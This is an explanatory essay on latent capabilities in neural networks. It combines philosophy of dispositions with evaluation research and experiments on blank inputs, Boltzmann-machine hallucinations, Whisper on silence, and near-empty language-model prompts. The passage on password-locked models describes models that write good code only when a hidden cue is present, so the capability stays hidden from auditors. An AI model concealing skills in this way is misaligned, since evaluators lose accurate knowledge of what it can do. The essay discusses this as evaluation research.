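# Whether trained neural networks retain latent capabilities when their inputs are absent

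## What is a latent capability, and in what ways can an input be absent?

A latent capability is a skill that a trained neural network has but does not show on the inputs it currently receives. For example, a language model that can translate French does not use that skill while summarising an English contract, and a model that can describe photographs does not describe any while its file is stored unused on a disk. Few people would conclude that either skill is gone, but the reasons for thinking it remains differ between the two cases. They are weaker in other cases, such as when engineers have continued training the network on different material. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms and one example small enough to check by hand.

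### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long arithmetic procedure that takes in numbers, which may stand for text, pixels or sound, and passes them through layers of simple units to produce other numbers. Each unit multiplies every input by the strength of its connection (the weight), adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on a value that depends on the total. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission compiled for Congress, uses "parameters" for all the numbers that a model learns, and treats weights and biases as two kinds of parameter. Researchers often call all of these numbers "weights". In this wider sense, the weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a network turns any input into an output.

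Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, equates learning with this updating. On this view, a snapshot of the current weights captures what the model knows.

Activations are the temporary values that a network computes while it processes a particular input. They differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay the same. Most current language models are transformers. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) points out that some of the matrices a transformer uses to transform its input are themselves computed during processing, by applying fixed matrices to that input. So when a transformer is not processing an input, it lacks some of the matrices that would act on one, as well as the intermediate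 results. It has only the fixed weights from which it would compute them.

A prompt is the input that a user or developer gives to a language model, such as a question or an instruction. It changes the model's activations but not its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained network further, usually on a small amount of data. For example, ByteDance made its video-captioning model, Tarsier2-Recap-7b, by fine-tuning a more general model from Alibaba.

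Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A deployed model learns nothing from its users, and new versions come from separate rounds of training. A chatbot that recalls a user's name reads the name from its input. Praise in the middle of a chat doesn't alter the weights either, as Transformer notes. This matters because, according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights.

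### Two units on a blank input

Consider a single unit with two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Its weights are 1 and 1 and its bias is −1.5. It fires when the sum is above zero and otherwise stays silent. (Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed all-or-nothing units of this general kind in 1943.) For inputs x₁ and x₂ the sum is

1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1.5

A second unit has the same bias, but its weights are 0 and 0. Its sum is therefore −1.5 whatever comes in.

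| Input | Sum, weights 1 and 1 | Fires? | Sum, weights 0 and 0 | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1.5 | no | −1.5 | no |
| (0,1) | −0.5 | no | −1.5 | no |
| (1,0) | −0.5 | no | −1.5 | no |
| (1,1) | 0.5 | yes | −1.5 | no |

The unit with weights 1 and 1 fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes logical AND. The unit with weights 0 and 0 never fires.

When both units receive (0,0), the closest that so small a device can get to a blank input, each computes a sum of −1.5 and does not fire. An observer who sees only this trial cannot tell which unit can compute AND, because a unit may fail to fire whether or not it has that capability.

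The observer could tell the two units apart by giving them the input (1,1). Neither unit fires on (1,0), but their sums differ (−0.5 and −1.5), so someone able to look inside could still distinguish them. Someone able to read the weights would need no input at all, though this is trivial only for small units like these, with three numbers each, and remains a research problem for networks with billions.

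Test scores can be misleading here too. The dead unit always outputs 0, which is correct for three of the four AND inputs, so it scores 75 per cent on the full set. It would score 100 per cent on a test that left out (1,1).

A blank input is still an input. Given (0,0), both units multiplied, added and compared the total with zero. A unit can even fire on a blank input. One with weights −1 and −1 and bias 0.5 fires on (0,0) and on no other pair of 0s and 1s. What a network produces on a blank input depends on its weights, and may have little to do with the skills that other inputs would bring out. A unit that nobody is running, by contrast, doesn't compute a sum at all.

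### Possessing and exhibiting a capability

The AND unit possesses a capability that it does not exhibit on (0,0). In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define "possess" and "exhibit" informally for AI systems, having found no rigorous account. A system exhibits a capability when it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses a capability when some "reasonable" prompt leads it to exhibit that capability, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

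Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, because if the model then translates well, its knowledge of French must have come from its weights. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not reasonable, because the model could succeed by looking words up, so success would show little about what it had stored.

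*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment with the same contrast. Researchers train a model on twenty facts, one after another, then ask it questions without including the facts in the prompt, so any effect of the training must come from its weights. For comparison, they give the original model, without this training, the relevant fact in the prompt along with the question. Both models may answer correctly, but only the first would be using something it had stored from the training.

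The definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which has no sharp boundary. A prompt could include three sample translations, or thirty, or a short glossary that happens to cover half the test. Each gives more help than an instruction to act as a translator and less than a full dictionary, and Greenblatt and colleagues do not say where reasonable help stops. The definition is still useful in clear cases, such as a password. If a meaningless string of characters brought out good translations, it would count as reasonable help, since nobody could learn French from it.

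Requiring good responses across a representative set guards against flukes. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asking it for the sum of 23 and 34. Its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. They also imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any answer, but it would be odd to credit it with every skill for that reason.

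Failure at a task can also be misleading, because the capability may still be present. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may fail to do so in a badly lit room. In the terms they borrow from linguistics, the bad lighting impairs Kevin's performance but not his competence. A language model's prompt is likewise one of the conditions that affect its performance, and rewording it can turn failure into success without changing the weights.

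One reasonable prompt that works across a fair range of questions shows that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can show that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might still succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor who doesn't know a prompt that works, even though one exists. The AND unit has only four possible inputs, so anyone can test them all and be certain. A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so a claim that it cannot do something usually reflects how thoroughly people have searched for a prompt that works.

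The definition deliberately covers only skills that prompting alone can bring out. A skill that no prompt brings out does not count as possessed, even if very little fine-tuning would produce it.

### Five cases of absent input

"The input is absent" can describe five situations. In four of them, the weights have not changed since the network last performed well.

| Case | Example | Weights |
|---|---|---|
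| Idle network | A translation model's file lies on a disk and no computer is running it. | unchanged |
| Blank input | An image classifier processes a picture in which every pixel is zero. | unchanged |
| Missing channel | A model that answers questions about X-rays receives the question but no X-ray. | unchanged |
| Missing cue | A model writes good code only when the prompt contains a password, and this prompt does not. | unchanged |
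| Withheld training data | A network that learned French goes on training on computer code alone. | changed |

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with a mathematical function, which consists of its architecture and parameters but not the hardware or surrounding software. We can write the model's output as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the weights. When the network is idle, nobody is evaluating the function. When the input is blank, someone evaluates the function at an x that carries no information about any task. When a channel is missing, x lacks one component but keeps the rest. When a cue is missing, x lacks a particular wording or signal but still contains the task. When developers withhold training data, θ itself is different, so the question is no longer about the same function.

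Blank inputs and missing channels are easy to confuse. If someone replaces an X-ray with a black square and keeps the question about it, the input has a missing channel but is not blank as a whole. The question still carries information, and a model may answer surprisingly well from that alone. A single full stop sent to a language model is a blank input, because it doesn't suggest any one task over another.

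The missing cue can be an ordinary request rather than something artificial like a password. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes three language models that did not, by default, include non-causal content, such as supernatural events, in stories and solutions to problems. When a prompt explicitly asked for such content, they produced it in 80 to 87 per cent of attempts. The paper treats these figures as a rough sign that the capability is present, not as a measure of its strength.

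If θ is unchanged, the network would respond to the full input today exactly as it would have yesterday, given the same surrounding software and settings. This does not show that the network had the skill in the first place, since the dead unit's weights are stable too. Philosophers of dispositions have argued in other settings over whether what something would do is enough for it to have a capability, and the same question applies to a network that is doing nothing at all.

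Some systems fall between the fifth case and the other four. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers methods that write information back into a system during use. One of them, TTT-E2E, updates parts of a language model as it processes a long text, by training it to predict what comes next. Each input to such a system is also training data, so a long run of inputs that never use a skill could gradually erode it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models.

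Further training can damage a network's existing skills. As *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) explains, a network encodes everything it has learned in a single list of numbers, and teaching it something new changes those same numbers. For example, fine-tuning a model to improve its mathematics may make its creative writing slightly worse.

The AND unit shows what such damage might look like. Suppose that training on another task lowers its bias from −1.5 to −2.5. The input (1,1) now gives −0.5, so the unit no longer fires on any of the four inputs. By the definition of Greenblatt and colleagues it no longer possesses AND, since no input brings it out, and its outputs are identical to those of the unit with weights 0 and 0. Yet both of its weights are still 1, so raising the bias by anything between 0.5 and 1.5 would fully restore AND, whereas no change of bias would make the zero-weight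 unit compute it.

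## Does a network that is not running still have its capabilities?

When someone switches off a computer running a translation model, the activations disappear but the weights stay on the disk. The next morning, the model translates French as well as it did the day before. It seems natural to say that it was still able to translate French during the night. Since it received no French and computed nothing while it was off, this claim is about what it would have done if someone had run it.

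Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. A thing with a disposition responds in a certain way under certain conditions, and it can have the disposition when those conditions do not hold. A glass in a cupboard is fragile although nothing is hitting it. It is difficult to say what its fragility consists of while it sits there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts that Rudolf Carnap introduced words like "soluble" through a test: if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule does not determine whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. A similar rule for networks would not determine whether a model that nobody is running has a capability.

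### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

Later philosophers, including Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, explained dispositions in terms of what a thing would do. On the simple conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. More generally, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to the stimulus.

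A file on a disk cannot receive a sentence, so the stimulus for a stored translation model must include loading the file into a suitable computer and starting the program, as well as the French sentence. If all of that counts as the stimulus, the idle model is clearly disposed to translate, because it would translate in response.

C. B. Martin showed in 1994 that the simple analysis can fail in both directions. Suppose a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, and a device makes the wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is live, yet it would not conduct if touched. The device is a fink, because testing the wire removes the disposition. A reverse fink makes a dead wire live at the moment of contact, so testing the wire gives it the disposition. (Some writers swap the two names.) Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird added another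 kind of counterexample, the mask. Packing material around a fragile glass stops it from breaking when struck but does not change the glass.

The same things could happen to a network. An anti-theft program that overwrites the weights with zeros whenever someone loads the file would be a fink. A loading program that replaces random weights with trained ones would be a reverse fink. Fine-tuning a model to test it may also be a reverse fink, if the extra training supplies the skill. A filter that blocks every translation before it reaches the user would be a mask.

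### Lewis's repair

The best-known repair comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Lewis imagines a sorcerer who does nothing to a fragile glass but resolves to cast a spell that will toughen it if anything ever strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from its production line, which are certainly fragile. Lewis concludes that it is fragile too, because he holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

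The duplicates share an internal structure that would combine with a blow to cause breaking. Lewis calls this structure the causal basis of the disposition and builds it into his analysis. Slightly simplified, an object is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and the object kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause the object to give r. He adds that B must be the object's whole contribution to the cause. Otherwise an object with half the necessary structure would qualify whenever the test supplied the other half.

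In a network, the obvious candidate for B is the weights. Under the repaired analysis, whether the network has a capability then depends on what would happen if someone ran it and the weights stayed as they are now.

| Stored file | Disposed to translate, on the simple analysis? | On Lewis's analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, ordinary loading program | yes | yes |
| Trained weights, program that wipes them on loading (fink) | no | yes |
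| Random weights, program that swaps in trained ones (reverse fink) | yes | no |
| Trained weights, filter that blocks every translation (mask) | no | no, if the response is text reaching the user |

Lewis rejected a simpler repair, which would hold all of the glass's intrinsic properties fixed during the test. A glass that could not bend, compress or vibrate would not break, however fragile it was. Likewise, a network whose whole internal state had to stay fixed could not change its activations, so it could not compute anything. The test therefore has to hold the weights fixed while letting the activations vary.

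The principle about duplicates is also useful in practice, because files are much easier to duplicate than glasses. An engineer who wants to know whether a stored model can still translate can copy the file, check that the copy matches the original number for number, and run the copy on another computer. If the copy translates, the original would too under the same software and settings. This holds even if an anti-theft program is set to wipe the original.

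Masks are harder for Lewis because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still does not break. Lewis suspected that this was mostly a matter of how we describe the disposition. We can say that the glass is disposed to break when struck and that the packing masks this disposition, or that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. He leaned towards the second description. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen extend this treatment to finks and so keep the simple analysis. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an unpacked duplicate would break when struck. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, then two duplicates have different dispositions, which Lewis denied in the case of the sorcerer.

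### Competence, performance and two kinds of ability

Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance helps describe the filtered model. The filter impairs the model's performance, as bad lighting impaired Kevin's, but leaves its competence, the underlying capacity, intact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to false-belief tests, which check whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. A child may fail such a test because she does not understand the question's wording. A language model with no training in following instructions may fail because it does not answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

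An idle network produces no output to judge, so its inactivity is weaker evidence of a missing capability than a failed test. A failed test at least shows that one prompt did not elicit the capability. Evidence that an idle network has a capability must come from earlier runs, copies of the network, or its weights.

Philosophers of action also distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When the player is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, they have the specific ability to serve because nothing more needs to be in place. When they are miles from any court and without a racquet, they lack the specific ability but keep the general one. A translation model stored on a disk resembles the player without a racquet. A model that is loaded and waiting for text also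 has the specific ability, even if nobody ever enters any text.

Some of the disagreement about idle networks probably comes from confusing specific abilities with general ones. Someone who says that a stored model "can't do anything" is right about its specific abilities. But the model could still have the general ability to translate, and people usually mean general ability when they ask what a model can do.

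### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

The traditional account of ability is also a conditional. It holds that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning models, without assuming that models are agents or have a will.

They first turn a capability into a set of queries, each with a condition for success. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, one query is the pair (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. Before the model can process a query, the evaluator must also settle the background conditions. These include the wording of the prompt, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, the model takes in) and the sampling procedure (the method of choosing the next token from the scores the model computes).

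Harding and Sharadin believe most practitioners would say that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. They object that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin, their expert on Ming vases, might have seen every vase in the test before and memorised the labels, or he might be sorting the vases by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn. They cite a real case of the second kind, in which the language model BERT scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using three crude rules. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer.

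Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about what the model is doing when it succeeds. They say a model is "trying" to do a task when its output is best explained by its being directed at that task, a use of the word that makes no claim about intentions. On their analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across the queries, it reliably succeeds if it tries.

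An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to add by changing its input. Suppose it answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, because the task is different, but not if the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", because only the wording is different. A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails the first check. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but it is likely to fail the second check because its answer will vary when only the wording changes.

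A model can count as trying even when its answer is wrong. A model whose totals are always one too low would answer 56, then 57 when 23 becomes 24, and 56 again when only the wording changes. It passes both checks, so its errors count against its ability to add.

The full evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Decide how to test the capability and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
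3. Run the model on every query and record its outputs.
4. Check each output for "trying", using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it has the capability. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw on parts of Harding and Sharadin's scheme in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, where they ask evaluators to specify exactly which system they tested and under what background conditions.

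Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the perturbation test has limits. It cannot distinguish between two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. It also requires changes that do not alter the task. For translation there may be none, since any change to the input may change what the model has to translate. They suggest that in such cases researchers may have to look inside the model.

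### A model that never "tries"

The conditional itself has a more serious problem. In logic, an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the conditional is vacuously true of any model that never tries the task.

Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. Its outputs do not depend on its inputs, so in their sense it never tries to do anything. Read literally, their analysis then implies that UNIFORM has every capability, which is the result they wanted to avoid. The same problem arises for the unit with weights 0 and 0, which never fires and so never "tries" to compute AND. It also arises for ordinary models, because the analysis requires only one suitable set of background conditions. An evaluator could put "Whatever I ask, output 57" in front of every query. The model would then never try to add, so no attempt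 would fail, and it would count as able to add whether or not it was.

Harding and Sharadin warn that the more outputs an evaluator discards in step 4, the weaker the evidence, and that we should be wary of claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries. For such models they suggest criteria that apply to internal states. This is sensible advice for evaluators, but it does not fix the definition, because it concerns how confident we should be, whereas UNIFORM satisfies the definition outright. Step 5 also does not allow an evaluator to report that there were too few attempts to tell.

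A better remedy appears in their discussion of how to compare models, where they say that evaluators need only consider background conditions in which the model does try. If the definition included this condition and required the model to make an attempt on some minimum share of queries, UNIFORM and the "output 57" prompt would no longer qualify. An idle network would be unaffected. It makes no attempts while it is in storage, but the requirement concerns whether it would make them when run under the background conditions.

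The stricter definition settles a case that Harding and Sharadin treat as difficult. Suppose that after training, a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They are inclined to say that the training has removed the ability. They also mention a possible amendment, under which a model can do something if some action is practically available to it (it has a fair probability of producing the output) and trying that action would accomplish the task. Requiring actual attempts leads to the same conclusion more simply. It also agrees with the definition of Greenblatt and colleagues, which requires a prompt that works.

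Philosophers of human ability have long faced this difficulty. Their standard examples are people who would succeed if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try. Some philosophers have hoped to avoid such problems by defining an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis it was meant to replace.

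### What has the capability?

So far, "the network" has meant whatever it is that can translate. That could be at least three different things, and whether a file on a disk has the ability to translate depends on which one we mean.

The first candidate for what has the capability is the function fixed by the architecture and weights, which is Harding and Sharadin's choice. Their best argument is that this matches how people talk about and test models. Nobody claims that a model can pass an exam only on certain processors. Evaluators routinely vary the prompt and the sampling procedure, and some even vary the tokenizer, but they treat the results as facts about the same model. The tests are therefore about whatever stays fixed across them. On this view, shutting down the computer makes no difference, because a function does not start or stop. The drawback is that a function cannot be destroyed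 either. If someone deleted every copy of the weights, the function would still exist in the sense that any mathematical object does, but it would be odd to say that the capability had survived. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice as largely a convention.

The second candidate is the running process. A stored file cannot respond to anything. A program must first copy its numbers into a computer's memory and arrange them into layers, and a transformer must still compute some of its matrices. One could therefore argue that the file cannot translate but can only become something that can, as a box of parts can become a radio.

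Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, support part of this view. They work within Basic Formal Ontology, a standard classification of general kinds of thing, and define a capability as a disposition whose realisation some organism or group has, or once had, an interest in. A disposition is grounded in its bearer's physical make-up, so the bearer cannot gain or lose it without changing physically. Dispositions are realised in processes. Software, in the sense of a pattern that can be copied between machines, has no material parts, so it cannot bear a capability. They treat statements about what an algorithm can do as shorthand for what hardware and software can do together.

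This counts against Harding and Sharadin's choice, but it does not show that the hardware has to be running. Beverley and colleagues also hold that an undamaged heater in an attic keeps its function, even if someone encases it in concrete. By the same reasoning, a computer with a translation model installed should keep its capability when it is switched off, since its structure is intact. They do speak of the combination as existing while the software is being executed, which suggests a stricter view, that the capability exists only during execution. That view is awkward because a loaded model performs no computation while it waits for a request, so it would lose the ability to translate after each answer and regain it with the next request. It is better to say that the physical machine has the capability and exercises it by running the computation.

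The third candidate is the whole system, including the tokenizer and the sampling procedure. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) is about agents and their surroundings, but it offers an argument that can be used here. It describes a battery, a wire and a bulb socket which together are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. All three are needed, so the disposition belongs to the whole. Similarly, a language model's core function turns a list of token numbers into a list of scores. It needs a tokenizer to take in a French sentence and a sampling procedure to produce an English one, so strictly speaking, only the complete system translates. Larger additions can matter too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi, but played reasonably once a surrounding program added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

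It is hard to know where this argument should stop, since the system also needs electricity to translate, and nobody would say that the power station can translate French. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. Lewis says that the disposition to cause this harm is the brother's, because its causal basis is in the brother. Likewise, if a system passes every sum to a calculator, the basis of its arithmetic is in the calculator. A translation model needs its tokenizer and sampling procedure, but they would work just as well with weights that had never been trained on French. The difference between a system that can translate and one that cannot is mostly in the weights.

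This is a good reason to look at the weights when asking whether a skill has survived, even if the weights are not strictly what has the skill. For an ordinary stored model, the three views imply the same result if someone loads it and types in a French sentence. They differ when something other than the weights is missing. Suppose an archive preserves a model's weights perfectly but loses its tokenizer, so nobody knows which number stands for which piece of text. The function is unchanged, and on Harding and Sharadin's view the capability is too. But the complete system no longer exists, and nothing can translate until someone works out the mapping.

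## What does a network produce when its input is blank or nearly blank?

A blank input carries no information about any task, so any content in the network's output must come from the weights. Whether that output is a sample of what the network can do depends largely on the architecture. An image classifier gives a single fixed answer, some recurrent networks settle into patterns stored during training, and a language model generates text on almost any subject.

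### Classifiers

Suppose a single-layer classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It computes a score for each class as Wx + b, where x is the list of pixel values, W holds the connection weights and b holds the biases. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If every pixel is zero, Wx is zero, so the scores equal the biases. If 70 per cent of the training photographs showed cats, the best guess without seeing the photograph is a 70 per cent chance of a cat. Biases of ln 0.7 for cats and ln 0.3 for dogs produce that probability.

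In a deeper network, the later layers apply their own weights to the constants from the first layer. The output is still fixed, but it is less obvious that it should be a sensible guess. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that it often is in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as rotated digits. The predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data.

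Looking for the cause, Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the biases determined most of the output. They also calculated a network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the best constant guess.

There are exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that networks with unbounded outputs may instead produce more and more extreme values as inputs become stranger. A black image is also not always neutral. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out 75 small squares in each photograph shifted the classifier ResNet-50 towards answers such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle", presumably because black squares look like parts of those things.

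The fixed answer may therefore reflect how common each class was in training, but it doesn't show whether the network can tell the classes apart. If every connection weight in the cat-and-dog classifier were set to zero, it would still output "70 per cent cat" for a blank image, but it would give the same output for every other image.

### Networks that settle into stored patterns

In a recurrent network, units feed their outputs back into the network, so activity can continue and change without outside input. The Hopfield network is a simple example. A network of four units, each in state +1 or −1, can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) by setting the connection between two units to +1 if the pattern gives them the same state and −1 if it gives them different states. The units then update one at a time. Each multiplies the states of the other three by its connections to them, adds up the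 results and takes the sign of the total as its new state.

Suppose the network starts at (+1, −1, −1, −1), with the second unit wrong. That unit's total is

(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

so it switches to +1, which completes the pattern. In fact, all 16 possible starting states lead either to the stored pattern or to its mirror image, (−1, −1, +1, +1), which nobody stored. A random start contains no information about the pattern, yet it will recover the pattern about half the time. But if every unit starts at exactly zero, every total is zero and nothing pushes the network either way. The pattern is in the connections in both cases, but some initial activity is needed to bring it out.

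### A deep Boltzmann machine with permanently empty input

A Boltzmann machine is like a Hopfield network, except that its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. It therefore keeps moving between patterns instead of stopping at one. A deep Boltzmann machine has a visible layer that holds the image and hidden layers that represent what is in it. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) uses a deep Boltzmann machine to model the hallucinations that some people have after losing their sight.

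Researchers trained two networks, each with three hidden layers, one on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and the other on 60,000 images of squares and triangles. They then held every visible unit at zero. To see what each hidden layer represented, they copied its states into a second copy of the network and ran that copy downwards to produce an image.

At first, activity fell in all three hidden layers and the decoded images were blank. Reichert and colleagues then let each hidden unit adjust its own bias after every round of trials, using the rule

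change in bias = rate × (normal activity − current activity)

A unit's normal activity was its average activity while the network processed the training images. A unit with a bias of −3 and no other input is on about 4.7 per cent of the time. If, for example, its normal activity is 20 per cent and the adjustment rate is 0.1, the first adjustment raises its bias by about 0.015.

The images stayed blank for a while as the biases rose. Then recognisable digits and shapes appeared abruptly, and activity began to recover faster. The images varied from trial to trial, and some of the poorer ones looked like mixtures of two digits.

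The connections between units did not change. A digit is a particular combination of active units, but the adjustment rule uses only each unit's own average activity, so it contains no information about which units should be active together. That information must have come from the connections. Consistent with this, networks that Reichert and colleagues trained without the top hidden layer did not learn to generate whole objects and could not produce these images.

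Biases are, broadly, weights too, so the network that produced digits strictly computed a different function from the one that produced blanks. But the change resembles raising the bias of the damaged AND unit, which restores a function the connections still support.

The network needed this extra mechanism partly because Reichert and colleagues held the visible units at zero. This gave the network an empty image, and a blank internal state was the correct representation of it. A Boltzmann machine generates data freely as part of its training, so if the visible units had been free to change, the network could in principle have produced digits without any adjustment. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that seeing black is not the same as not seeing. They ask readers to treat their images as stand-ins for activity at an early stage of vision, so that zeros mean a lack of signals rather than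 a dark scene.

Several variations help to show what triggers the images:

- With random white dots on 10 per cent of the pixels, the images appeared after less adjustment than with a completely blank input.
- With one digit or shape shown permanently, the network represented it correctly at first. Other objects then replaced it, although the input had never been blank.
- With only the top half of the input blanked during adjustment, the network later produced objects in that half alone, and most of them were small enough to fit.

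The second variation suggests that the trigger is a lack of variety in the input, since a single image leaves many units less active than normal. Reichert and colleagues also continued training the network on empty input, instead of only adjusting its biases. The network learned to represent the empty input and lost the ability to produce the images.

Other recurrent networks need no such adjustment. Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to keep track of a position from information about movement, while random noise disturbed their activity. To stay accurate, such a network has to correct for the noise by moving its activity towards states that were common during the task. When the movement information stops, the noise and the correction both continue. Writing r for the network's activity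 and p(r) for how common that activity was during the task, each small step is

change in r = σ² × (gradient of log p(r)) × Δt + √2 × σ × noise

where σ sets the strength of the noise and Δt is the length of the step. The first term pulls the activity towards familiar states and the second pushes it around at random. The activity therefore wanders through states that correspond to places the network once tracked. The factor of √2 means that the noise has twice its usual variance, which the exact mathematical result requires, though Krishna and colleagues say that other values also work reasonably well.

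What a network produces also depends on settings that have little to do with what it learned. In *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) added negative feedback to trained networks of this kind. This made the networks' activity range more widely but move more slowly. Adding momentum as well made the activity both wide-ranging and fast.

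### Speech recognition over silence

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, should write nothing when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that it produced words for 40.3 per cent of 301,317 clips without speech. The clips were mostly everyday sounds, but some were silence or artificial noise. About a quarter of the outputs with words were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching", which the researchers trace to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

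Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the same version of Whisper on 42 clips of quiet room sound. The model wrote words for 61.9 per cent of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. Zolkepli's explanation is that the part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model with sound as an additional input, so it still writes likely text when the sound provides no evidence.

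Whisper's tendency to write words for quiet clips can change separately from how well it transcribes speech. Two other versions both wrote words for fewer quiet clips than the original model, which recognised 69.8 per cent of the phrases in the test recordings. An existing fine-tuned version wrote words for 16.7 per cent of the quiet clips but recognised only 41.1 per cent of the phrases. Zolkepli's best version wrote words for 2.4 per cent of the clips and recognised 82.7 per cent of the phrases.

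### Language models with almost no prompt

A language model writes by sampling one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text so far. It normally continues a prompt, but when its only input is a marker for the start of a text, it samples from its unconditioned distribution, which covers every kind of text it might produce.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tested nearly blank inputs. They wrote 36 short prompts that name no topic, such as "Actually,", "Let's think step by step." and a single question mark. They also left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate the user's text from the assistant's. They drew 256,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens, 16,000 from each of 16 models, and used another language model to label the topics.

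| Model family | Models | Notable topics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | programming 27.1%, mathematics 24.6% | under 0.05% |
| Llama | 5 | literature 9.1%, psychology 7.6%, philosophy 6.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | programming and mathematics 19.9% together | 4.6% |
| Qwen | 7 | programming and mathematics 22.7% together, many multiple-choice questions | 2.6% |

Kwon and Zou found that 6.8 per cent of all samples were degenerate, meaning that a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and filled at least 5 per cent of the output. The rate ranged from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen.

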